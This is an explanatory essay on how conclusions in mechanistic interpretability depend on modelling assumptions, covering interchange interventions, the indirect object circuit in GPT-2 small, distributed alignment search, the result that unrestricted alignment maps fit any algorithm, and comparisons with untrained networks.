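# How interpretability conclusions depend on modelling assumptions, and how to report it

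## What does an interpretability conclusion assume?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by describing the algorithm it carries out. A language model such as GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the next word of a text through a very long series of additions and multiplications. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every number in the calculation, but researchers want a description short enough for a person to follow. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences about one person giving something to another, and gives a typical description: "Name Mover Heads output the remaining name."

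That sentence assumes that attention heads, the parts of the network that move information from word to word, are the right units to divide the network into. It assumes that "the remaining name" is a quantity the network uses, and not just an outsider's label for the output. It also assumes that the parts of the network the study didn't examine can safely be left out of the explanation, and that replacing a head's output with an average is a fair way to find out what the head did. Finally, it assumes that prompts built from 15 templates represent the task, and that the difference between two names' scores is the right thing to measure. These assumptions are all reasonable, but changing any of them might have changed the conclusion.

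### Activations, circuits and causal models

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, for each position. In every layer, 12 attention heads copy information between positions, and then a block of neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), updates each position separately. The model converts the final vector at each position into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input.

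A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a behaviour. A high-level causal model, by contrast, is a small graph of named variables and functions, proposed as a description of what the network computes. It might have a variable called "duplicated name", which appears nowhere in the network's code. An alignment map is the function that translates the network's activations into the high-level model's variables. It specifies which activations belong to each variable and how to read the variable's value from them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, point out that whether a network implements an algorithm is always relative to a particular alignment. Under the formal definition of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*,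 activations not assigned to any variable go into a leftover group that the high-level description ignores.

### One swap, worked through

The standard example, from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), is a hypothetical network that receives three digits, x1, x2 and x3, and outputs their sum. A person would probably add the first two and then the third, so a natural high-level causal model has one intermediate variable, P = x1 + x2, and outputs P + x3. Suppose a researcher guesses that the activation at some location L carries P.

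To test the guess, she runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), for which P is 3 and the output is 6. She then runs it on a source input, (4, 1, 0), for which P is 5, and saves the activation at L. Finally, she reruns the base input, replaces the activation at L with the saved one, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. This is called an interchange intervention. The same swap in the high-level causal model sets P to 5 and leaves x3 at 3, so it predicts 5 + 3 = 8. If the network outputs 8, the guess has passed this test. The network would be unlikely to output 8 by chance, because 8 is the right answer to neither input.

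But L might carry something else, and other contents lead to other predictions:

| What L carries | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x1 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| x2 | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 |
| x3 | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 |
| x1 + x2 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| x2 + x3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| x1 + x3 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| x1 + x2 + x3 | 5 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 |

Of the candidates on this list, only x1 + x2 gives an output of 8. An output of 5 would not distinguish x2 from the full sum, and an output of 6 would not distinguish x1 + x3 from nothing. The source input (4, 1, 5) would separate both pairs.

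So researchers run many swaps and report the share that come out as predicted, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the predicted output) / (all swaps run)

If 850 out of 1,000 swaps match, IIA is 0.85. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama adds, still defines IIA as this proportion.

IIA depends on which swaps are run. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, defines it as an average over a probability distribution of interventions, which the researcher has to choose. The three-digit sum shows how much this choice can matter. Its 1,000 possible inputs give a million ordered pairs of base and source. Say L carries only x1, but the researcher's hypothesis is that it carries x1 + x2. If she draws pairs uniformly, the network gives the predicted output only when base and source share the same x2, which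 happens one time in ten, so IIA is 0.10. If all her pairs share x2, perhaps because she built each source input by changing one digit other than x2, IIA is 1.00 even though the hypothesis is still false. If base and source are always the same input, IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy on the task.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this experiment on a real network. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then tested the seven variables in the table above at every layer. Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three single numbers with high IIA. By layer 11, they could locate only the full sum. In between, x1 + x2 scored higher than the other two pairwise sums, but none of the three was fully accurate. Pîslar and colleagues raise the question of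 whether a description that scores, say, 70 percent is mostly right or altogether misleading, which a reader can't tell from the score alone.

A perfect score can also be misleading. The full sum reached an IIA of 1 at every layer, including the early ones, where the other results suggest that the network had not yet added anything. This happened because the model "output = full sum" has no intermediate step that could be wrong, so any set of activations that determines the answer will pass the test.

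### Patching, recovery and ablation

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run into another to measure its effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms because usage is inconsistent. Some papers also count ablations as patches, and at least one counts arbitrary edits to an activation.

In practice there is often a difference in what researchers do with the result. IIA compares the output with a prediction, so it needs a high-level causal model. Many patching studies have none, and ask only how far the output moves. They start with a clean prompt, on which the model behaves as expected, and a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information needed for the right answer. They then copy one clean activation into the corrupted run and compute

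recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the same score, such as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. With invented numbers: if the score is 3.5 on the clean prompt, 0.5 on the corrupted prompt and 2.0 after the patch, recovery is 1.5 / 3.0, or one half. In the older vocabulary of causal mediation analysis, this is the indirect effect through the patched component divided by the total effect of changing the prompt. Recovery can fall below 0, when a component pushes against the right answer, and it can exceed 1. The corrupted prompt appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so a different corruption is in effect a different question.

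Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. Wang and colleagues tried zero and found the results noisy. They explain this by saying that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the network may rely on a head's typical output as a constant. They used averages instead, computed separately for each template over prompts with three unrelated names in place of the original two. These averages remove information about which names appeared but preserve the grammar.

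### The indirect object circuit of 2022

The study that used these averages, which much later work returns to, tested indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other name 99.3 percent of the time, with an average gap of 3.56 logits. The average probability of the right name was only 49 percent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task and model, reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent. A stricter rule for success or a different set of prompts could explain the difference. Even the claim that the model can do this task depends on how one scores it.

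Wang and colleagues started from a simple algorithm that would solve the task: find all the names so far, drop any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. They then worked backwards from the output using a technique they called path patching, which replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes through the network, to separate each head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they named Name Mover Heads, directly raised the right name's score. These heads attended mostly to Mary, with an average attention probability of 0.59. In a separate test of copying, the input name was among the top five predictions over 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) in layers 7 and 8 reduced the Name Mover Heads' attention to John, and earlier heads detected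 that John had occurred twice. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

To test it, they ablated every head outside the circuit and measured faithfulness, which is how much of the full network's behaviour remains when only the circuit is intact. The average logit gap between the two names fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the original performance.

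The study also reports tests that went less well. When the researchers knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the gap between the names dropped by just 5 percent because other heads took over. They added eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads to the circuit. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full network differently, and found differences of up to 3.09 logits, nearly the whole effect. When they inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the model rated John as more likely than Mary on 23 percent of prompts, up from under 1 percent. The heads that detect duplicates could no longer distinguish the two names, though Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what happens on such prompts.

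The circuit is now common knowledge in the field. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main types of head, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research and Berkeley. But the evidence supports less than this familiarity suggests. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that researchers who study circuits would like to conclude that a circuit is a key mediator of a behaviour, but have shown only that one chosen ablation changes the behaviour on the prompts they tried. This is a real causal effect, but it does not show that the behaviour is located in this circuit and no other.

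### Three families of assumption

The choices behind results like these fall into three families, and the IOI study had to make one of each.

One family of assumptions concerns variables, meaning which quantities to look for and how activations encode them. Wang and colleagues took whole attention heads as their units, whereas earlier work on circuits had used features, which are directions in the space of activations. The choice can reverse a conclusion. Geiger, Wu and colleagues built a tiny network with two hidden units that computes whether two statements are both true. Swapping the values of single units gave outputs that the obvious algorithm did not predict, so the network seemed not to implement it. After they rotated the coordinates of the two units by 20 degrees, every swap gave the output the algorithm predicted. The network had not changed, and they call their earlier negative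 conclusion "spurious". Freedom in the encoding also has a drawback, because a map that may take any form can fit nearly any algorithm.

Another family of assumptions concerns the graph, meaning which variables depend on which and what the researcher leaves out. A network that adds x1 and x2 first gives the same answers as one that adds x2 and x3 first, and Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, since useless steps can always be added. The IOI circuit is a graph of attention heads only. The researchers left the MLPs running but did not study them. Removing any single MLP except the one in the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them after the first layer left the model unable to do the task. So the MLPs matter, but the published graph omits them. It was also not the only graph that passed, since a smaller circuit, without the backup heads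 and the heads that make the right name less likely, was about as faithful as the full one.

The remaining assumptions concern interventions: what the researcher replaces an activation with, which inputs the replacement comes from, and which output she measures. Replacing an activation with zero and replacing it with its average are both called ablation, but they gave different pictures of GPT-2 small. An intervention may also activate components that were previously idle, as happened with the backup heads. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the absence of this effect as one of the identification assumptions for activation patching, which are the conditions that must hold for a causal claim to follow from the measurements.

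When two analyses of the same network disagree, the cause may lie in any of these families, or in none of them. Sampling error is the variation that comes from testing a limited set of prompts, and it shrinks as the researcher adds more. Sensitivity to assumptions means that the conclusion changes when the researcher chooses different but equally defensible variables, graphs or interventions. Adding prompts does not remove it. Identification fails when rival explanations predict the same result for every measurement the experiment allows, so more data from that experiment cannot decide between them. This happened with x2 and the full sum for the source input (4, 1, 0).

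### Why full access does not settle the matter

Interpretability conclusions depend on modelling assumptions even though researchers have a great deal of control over neural networks. An economist cannot rerun a recession, but an interpretability researcher can rerun a network as often as she likes and change any number inside it. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues call networks "completely closed and controlled systems", in which the usual problem of unobserved causes does not arise. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues go further and argue that researchers can already account for everything a network does at the level of individual numbers, because they have its weights.

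For the three-digit sum, a researcher could eliminate sampling error by running all million swaps at L. She would then have a complete record of which output follows each swap. To conclude that "the network computes x1 + x2 at L", she would still have to decide whether L is the right set of activations to swap and how many failures are acceptable. Suppose 999,000 swaps match the hypothesis and 1,000 do not. The hypothesis is 99.9 percent accurate on average, but under a worst-case standard, which one earlier definition of approximate abstraction uses, its score depends only on the worst failure. The general measure in *Causal Abstraction* leaves the researcher to choose how to compare two states, how to weight the interventions, and how to combine the comparisons into one number.

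As Pîslar and colleagues write, causal abstraction does not specify which interventions a researcher should evaluate. A decent argument for interchange interventions is that a transplanted activation comes from an actual input, so the high-level causal model assigns it a definite meaning. An activation set to zero may not correspond to any input, in which case the high-level model doesn't predict what should happen next. I know of no measurement that could replace this argument, because the dispute is about which measurements count.

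The full record can't be obtained in practice for a large network anyway. To check that the IOI circuit was complete, Wang and colleagues would have had to remove every possible subset of the circuit's parts from both the circuit and the whole model, and compare the two each time. The circuit has 26 heads, which gives about 67 million subsets, so they tested only a sample. They found the worst discrepancies only with the most aggressive of their three sampling methods.

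Access to a model's internals makes it possible to answer any exactly stated question exactly. Joshi and colleagues call the target of such a question the estimand, a term from statistics for the precise quantity an experiment is meant to measure. The claim "Name Mover Heads output the remaining name" does not specify an estimand. A claim that does, and that a second laboratory could check, is "With every head outside the circuit set to its average over same-template prompts with unrelated names, the mean logit gap between the two names is 87 percent of its original value."

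## How flexible may the map from activations to variables be?

"Location L carries x1 + x2" does not specify an estimand either, because it leaves out how L carries the sum. L is a vector of perhaps hundreds of numbers. One of them might equal the sum, all of them might shift a little whenever the sum changes, or extracting the sum might take a long calculation. To swap the part of L that corresponds to x1 + x2, a researcher needs an alignment map that separates that part from the rest. The more kinds of map she tries, the more likely she is to find one under which her hypothesis holds, whatever the network does.

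### Distributed alignment search

Early work on causal abstraction assigned each variable its own group of neurons and searched the possible groupings by brute force. Geiger, Wu and colleagues replaced this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the map by gradient descent. In their two-unit network, which is small enough to work through by hand, rotating the coordinates by 20 degrees reversed the conclusion.

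The network takes two statements, p and q, coded as 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8, which happens only when both statements are true. The high-level causal model has one variable for p and one for q. If the base input has p false and q true, and the source input has both true, then swapping the source's value of p into the base should make the network output "true".

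Swapping h1 does not achieve this. The base activations are (−0.34, 0.94) and the source activations are (0.60, 1.28), so the swap gives (0.60, 0.94). These add up to 1.54, and the network answers "false". DAS makes the swap in different coordinates:

1. Multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix. With the right rotation, the base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1).
2. Pick a subspace for the variable, here the first coordinate, and overwrite the base's value with the source's. The base is now (1, 1).
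3. Multiply by the inverse rotation, which gives (0.60, 1.28).
4. Let the rest of the network run. The sum is 1.88, and the network answers "true".

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. The researcher fixes the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. For every training swap, the high-level causal model determines the answer the network should give, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make that answer more probable, leaving the network's weights unchanged. IIA counts hits and misses, so it has no useful gradient, and training instead minimises a smoother quantity, the average of −log(probability of the causal model's answer). The researcher then reports IIA on held-out swaps.

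Geiger, Wu and colleagues used DAS on a network trained on a task called hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of objects and should output "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They found a rotation with an IIA of 100 percent for an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. They also reached 100 percent on a language model that classifies whether one sentence entails another, using a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split the subspace for this variable into two parts that held the identities of the two words. The subspace therefore held two words that the model had not yet compared, rather than the entailment relation between them, and the perfect IIA did not reveal this.

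### Does a variable have to lie in a flat subspace?

Because a rotation keeps straight lines straight, DAS can find a variable only if the network stores it in a linear subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat region in the space of activations. The linear representation hypothesis is the view that networks generally store variables this way. Searching for groups of neurons makes the stricter assumption that variables line up with individual neurons. A more permissive view is that networks may encode variables along curves or in any other shape.

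The evidence on linearity is hard to combine, partly because researchers classify the same finding differently. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite this as an example of non-linear encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite the same study for linear features that need more than one dimension, and add that they know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. The second classification seems more useful for choosing a map, because a circle fits inside a plane, so DAS could capture the days of the week if the researcher gave the variable two coordinates.

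A better counterexample comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences and found what they called "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction recorded which symbol it stood for and its length recorded the symbol's position. If the same symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay on the same line, so no rotation could give the two positions separate coordinates. The networks were tiny and the task was artificial, but the result shows that gradient descent can produce codes that DAS would miss.

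The obvious remedy is to allow more flexible maps, but this causes a much worse problem.

### With a free map, any algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof assumes conditions that many networks meet at least approximately.

One condition is input-injectivity, which means that two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer. Every layer then retains all the information about the input, including information the network never uses. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer (the type of network behind GPT-2) with random starting weights has this property with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. They also checked 1.28 million inputs ten times for a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

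The other important condition is output-surjectivity. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of that layer's activations must make the rest of the network give that answer. No actual input has to produce this setting. Some language models may fail the condition because their final layer is too narrow, so some tokens can never be the most likely output, but this seems rare in practice.

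The theorem covers interchange interventions. Its remaining conditions are that the inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can, that the network has a neuron for each variable and a spare one in every layer, and that it gets the task right.

The proof constructs the map as a large lookup table. In the three-digit sum, for example, L holds a different vector for each of the 1,000 inputs, by injectivity. We can number the inputs from 1 to 1,000 and let the map translate the vector for input n into new coordinates, each of which is enough to identify n. We then assign the first coordinate to P = x1 + x2 and leave the others unassigned. Since n determines x1 + x2, the first coordinate determines P, which is all the definition requires.

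Replacing the first coordinate of a base input b with that of a source input s gives a mixture in which one coordinate identifies s and the others identify b. Unless s and b are the same, no ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map does not yet assign it an activation vector, and whoever constructs the map is free to choose one. The mixture identifies both inputs, which is enough to calculate the high-level causal model's prediction, x1 + x2 from s plus x3 from b. By surjectivity, some vector at L makes the rest of the network output that number. A small enough change to that vector leaves the answer unchanged, so infinitely many vectors work, and each of the 999,000 possible mixtures can have its own. Once each mixture has such a vector, every swap gives the predicted output and IIA is 1.00. For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by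 layer and uses the spare neurons to carry information forward.

In this construction the lookup table does the adding. The network only has to produce distinct vectors and be able to output each number when given a suitable vector. An absurd algorithm would therefore score just as well. Suppose a variable Q records whether x1 is even, and the algorithm outputs the sum if Q is correct and 0 if it isn't. On ordinary inputs Q is always correct, so the algorithm gives the right sum. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 1, 0), the swap sets Q to "even" while x1 is 1, so the predicted output is 0. The table can map this combination to a vector that makes the network output 0, and it can match the prediction for every other swap in the same way. IIA would be perfect, but that wouldn't justify concluding that the network checks whether its first digit is even.

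### What learned maps can do

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn from data. To test this, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a more powerful map, a reversible residual network (RevNet). A RevNet is a neural network that can be inverted exactly, and adding or widening layers increases its capacity. They compared the RevNet with rotations and with the simplest option, which leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best ones to swap.

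For hierarchical equality, they used a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons each, which solved the task with over 99 percent accuracy. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 others. With rotations, they reproduced a pattern from the original DAS study: IIA for the equality variables was high in the early layers and fell substantially in the third. This fall could mean that the network works out the equalities early and has merged them into an answer by the third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet, though, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. We can't tell from IIA alone whether the RevNet found equalities that the third layer stores in a curved form or constructed them from the remaining information about the input.

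Testing a network with random weights can separate these possibilities, since such a network has not learned any algorithm. The best of five attempts with the most powerful map still reached an IIA of over 80 percent for the algorithm with both equalities, on a yes-or-no task where guessing would give about 50 percent. That score is well short of perfect, but a researcher who saw nothing else might well publish it.

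For one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in one step, IIA stayed at around 50 percent with every map, even the RevNet. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists if its conditions hold, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why training had not found one. When they trained the RevNet on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99 percent on those same swaps, but with the full 1.28 million it did not exceed 55 percent even on its training data. They concluded that this RevNet was probably too small to represent the complicated map that the proof describes. The theorem's claim about "any algorithm" therefore does not yet hold for the maps that people actually train, and how close they come depends on the algorithm.

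The results on language models are more troubling. Sutter and colleagues tested the IOI task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which researchers can examine at many stages of training. Their candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names repeat in the same order (A and B, then A gives to B) or in reverse (A and B, then B gives to A). The algorithm uses this variable to pick the right name. The only possible answers were the first tokens of the two names, so guessing would again be right about half the time.

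Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Sutter and colleagues could still align the algorithm with models of every size, including the two that were too small to learn it. With random weights, models of all sizes reached an IIA of 100 percent. The small models scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

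The theorem doesn't cover these random networks, because it assumes a network that solves the task. Swapping an input with itself only reproduces the network's ordinary answer, so the perfect scores must come from swaps between different inputs, where the map determines which vector the rest of the network receives. A simple check is to compare IIA with the network's accuracy without intervention. If IIA is far higher, the map is probably solving part of the task.

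Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn IOI at around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage they tested, including with random weights, so its score could not be used to tell when the model had learned the task. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Rotations came close to one only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Training seems to make the variable easier to reach with simple maps, and the simplest map that works may be more informative than the best score any map achieves.

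### Would it be enough to allow only linear maps?

Restricting the map to linear functions blocks the proof, because a rotation cannot act as an arbitrary lookup table. Another reason to prefer linear maps is that later layers begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so they can easily use information that is available linearly. Neuroscientists make a similar argument when they fit linear models to brain recordings, though some consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others too restrictive.

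But the restriction assumes something about how the model encodes the variable, which the researcher may want to find out. If IIA under a rotation falls in the third layer, either that layer no longer encodes the variable or it encodes it in a form that a rotation can't recover. The Pythia results seem to favour linear maps, since the linear scores tracked what the model could do. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear maps are preferable but admit that they cannot turn it into a formal argument.

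Linear maps can also be powerful. A rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 adjustable numbers, while a rotation of the 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small's residual stream has 294,528. On Pythia, the linear map sometimes reached a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map too had learned some of the task. Sutter and colleagues note that earlier studies, including the original work on DAS, sometimes found above-chance scores on random networks with linear maps. Even with a linear map, a swap in a learned subspace may work by activating a normally idle pathway, and several algorithms may fit the same network.

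### Can the map pass a harder test?

Geiger, Harding and Icard largely accept the theorem. In their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. If the class has no limits then, under the theorem's conditions, every network implements every algorithm. They compare this with the arguments of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that on a naive definition of computation almost any physical object would count as running almost any program. An unrestricted map still provides a kind of control, because it specifies which intervention on the network will produce each result that the algorithm predicts. But they argue that it may not provide a good explanation, because an explanation should help people predict behaviour they haven't yet seen.

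One of their examples is a child who solves the hierarchical equality puzzle with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she judges whether each pair matches and then compares the two judgements, she should also succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces. A lookup table for shapes and faces gives no basis for predicting how she would do with arrows. They also cite work by Huang and colleagues, where variables located with linear maps helped predict how a language model would behave on altered versions of a task.

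This is a good standard, but the usual way of applying it is too weak. Sutter and colleagues computed all their main IIA scores on swaps held out from the map's training, and untrained models still scored 100 percent. A random split puts the same names and sentence patterns in both the training and test sets. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. If the map had found a general code for the order of the names, IIA should have stayed high.

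For the three-digit sum, a researcher could similarly train the map only on inputs without a 7 and test it on inputs that contain one. If the network stores x1 + x2 as a quantity that grows steadily along some direction, a map that has found the direction has a decent chance of passing. A map that is only a lookup table should fail, because it has no entries for the new inputs. Failure would be harder to interpret than success, since a flexible map can overfit its training data even when the network represents the variable.

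Geiger, Harding and Icard are also reassured by how hard the unrestricted maps are to find, noting that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the necessary interventions even with reversible networks. That fits the algorithm that copies the first object, but not the equality algorithms or IOI, where reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps. The difficulty of learning therefore rules out some absurd alignments, but evidently not all of them.

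### What should complexity cost?

Another response is to allow maps of any complexity but penalise the more complex ones. The same issue arose earlier with probes, which are small models that learn to read a variable, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute the variable on its own, so its success does not show that the network had computed it. Many researchers turned to interventions partly in the hope of escaping this problem, reasoning that if changing an activation changes the behaviour in the predicted way, the network must be using it. Sutter and colleagues show that the problem returns when researchers learn the map, because they then use it to change the activations as well as to read them.

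Research on probes has produced several ways to account for a probe's complexity. Hewitt and Liang measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and Arora and colleagues have since applied this control to causal abstraction. Pimentel and colleagues plotted accuracy against complexity instead of choosing a single probe. Voita and Titov counted the bits needed to describe the labels with the probe's help. None of these methods ended the dispute, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity. It is also unclear how to compare the complexity of a deep, narrow map with that of a shallow, wide one.

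Geiger, Harding and Icard offer some support for favouring simplicity, citing evidence that neural networks tend to compress their data as they learn. A compact description may therefore resemble what the network has learned. But this is only a tendency, and it does not determine how much to penalise a map for each layer.

### Comparing with an untrained network

A researcher can avoid setting a price by plotting IIA against map capacity and drawing the same curve for an untrained copy of the network. At each capacity, the untrained curve estimates how much of the score the map can produce without any help from training. The results for the largest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, already give a rough version of this plot:

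| Alignment map | IIA with random weights | IIA after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | below perfect | close to perfect |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | below perfect | perfect |
| RevNet, 4 layers | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| RevNet, 8 layers | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |

Only the upper two rows are evidence that training gave the model something resembling the name-order variable, although the trained model scores just as well in the lower two. A paper that reported only the eight-layer result would provide no such evidence, despite a perfect IIA.

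A fair comparison uses the same architecture, layer, algorithm, number of swapped coordinates and map training data for both networks. Several sets of random weights are better than one, and the average over repeated attempts is safer than the best, because a flexible map is more likely to score well by chance. The test set should contain names or digits absent from the map's training data, since an ordinary random split was too easy for the untrained Pythia models. Each curve should also appear beside the network's accuracy without any swap.

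If the two curves coincide at a given capacity, IIA at that capacity is no evidence that the trained network uses the variable, although it may. The trained curve can also fall below the untrained one, as it did for the two smallest Pythia models. Random weights preserve nearly all information about the input, while training may compress the parts that the task does not need, so a flexible map can sometimes fit an untrained network more easily than a trained one. The most convincing result would be a wide gap between the curves at low capacity that persists on new names and narrows only when the map can do the task by itself.

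## Does the choice of units change the conclusion?

Even with a simple alignment map, a researcher must decide what kind of part to look for before she can swap "the part of L that carries x1 + x2". The usual candidates are neurons, directions, subspaces and the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each choice rests on a different assumption about how the network stores information, and a hypothesis can pass with one kind of unit and fail with another.

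Choosing single neurons as units assumes that the network represents each variable with its own neuron. This is somewhat reasonable in an MLP, because the layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things (polysemanticity). Choosing a direction, which is a weighted mixture of neurons, assumes only that the variable is a single number stored along a straight line. A subspace of two or more dimensions can also capture variables that don't fit on a line, such as the day of the week, which can be stored as a circle.

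To find a direction or a subspace, DAS needs a high-level causal model. An SAE learns its features without one, by rewriting each activation vector as a sum:

activation ≈ constant + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + f3·d3 + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input and is never negative. Training penalises both approximation errors and active features, so nearly every f is zero on any given input. This method assumes that an activation is a sum of a few features from a long list, and the researcher chooses the list's length.

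### A direction that works through a silent neuron

With an unrestricted map, any algorithm fits. A single straight line is about as restricted as a map can be, yet Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch along a line can succeed even where the network doesn't use that line. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), multiplies them by the output weights (0, 2, 1) and adds the results, so the output is x. Only the third neuron contributes to the output, because the first has a weight of 0 and the second, despite its weight of 2, always has a value of 0.

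Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 3, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). A patch along the direction (1, 1, 0) goes like this:

1. Subtract the base from the source, which gives (2, 0, 2).
2. Keep only the part of this difference that lies along (1, 1, 0), which is (1, 1, 0).
3. Add it to the base, which gives (2, 1, 1).
4. Compute the output: 0·2 + 2·1 + 1·1 = 3.

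The network now gives the answer for the source input, although the patch never touched the third neuron. The first neuron differed by 2 between the two runs, and the patch moved half of that difference into the second neuron, which the output does read. Other patches between the same two runs give different results:

| What the patch replaces | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
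| First neuron | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 1) | −1 |
| First and second neurons together | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |

A researcher who tested single neurons would conclude that only the third one carries x. If she searched over directions, she could equally report the direction (1, 1, 0). Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because patching along that direction activates a dormant pathway instead of locating a variable the network was already using.

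### Does this happen in language models?

MLP layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each has 3,072 neurons, but its output weights map their activations to only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect downstream. Makelov and colleagues studied the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads of the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

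They used DAS to find one direction for name position, meaning whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. They then tested the direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. For comparison, they ran the same search in the residual stream after layer 8. Their main measure was the share of the logit gap between the two names that the patch removes. At 100 percent, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong one.

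| What they patched | Share of gap removed | Patches that made the model output the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus the part that the output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus the part that the Name Mover Heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

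As in the toy network, most of the effect in the MLP depended on a component that cannot influence the output on its own. Patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect in the same test. It also passed two other checks. Only the S-Inhibition Heads wrote name position to it, and it closely matched the direction to which the Name Mover Heads' attention was most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78, against roughly 0.03 for random directions).

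The problem remains when the MLP patch uses a larger subspace, so a single direction being too narrow to capture name position probably doesn't explain it. Patching 100 dimensions removed 62 percent of the gap, but only 17 percent once Makelov and colleagues had separated the ignored parts from the rest. They also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the change from its patch to the real layer's output. This had a larger effect than the direction from the trained MLP, which is the same warning sign as the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models.

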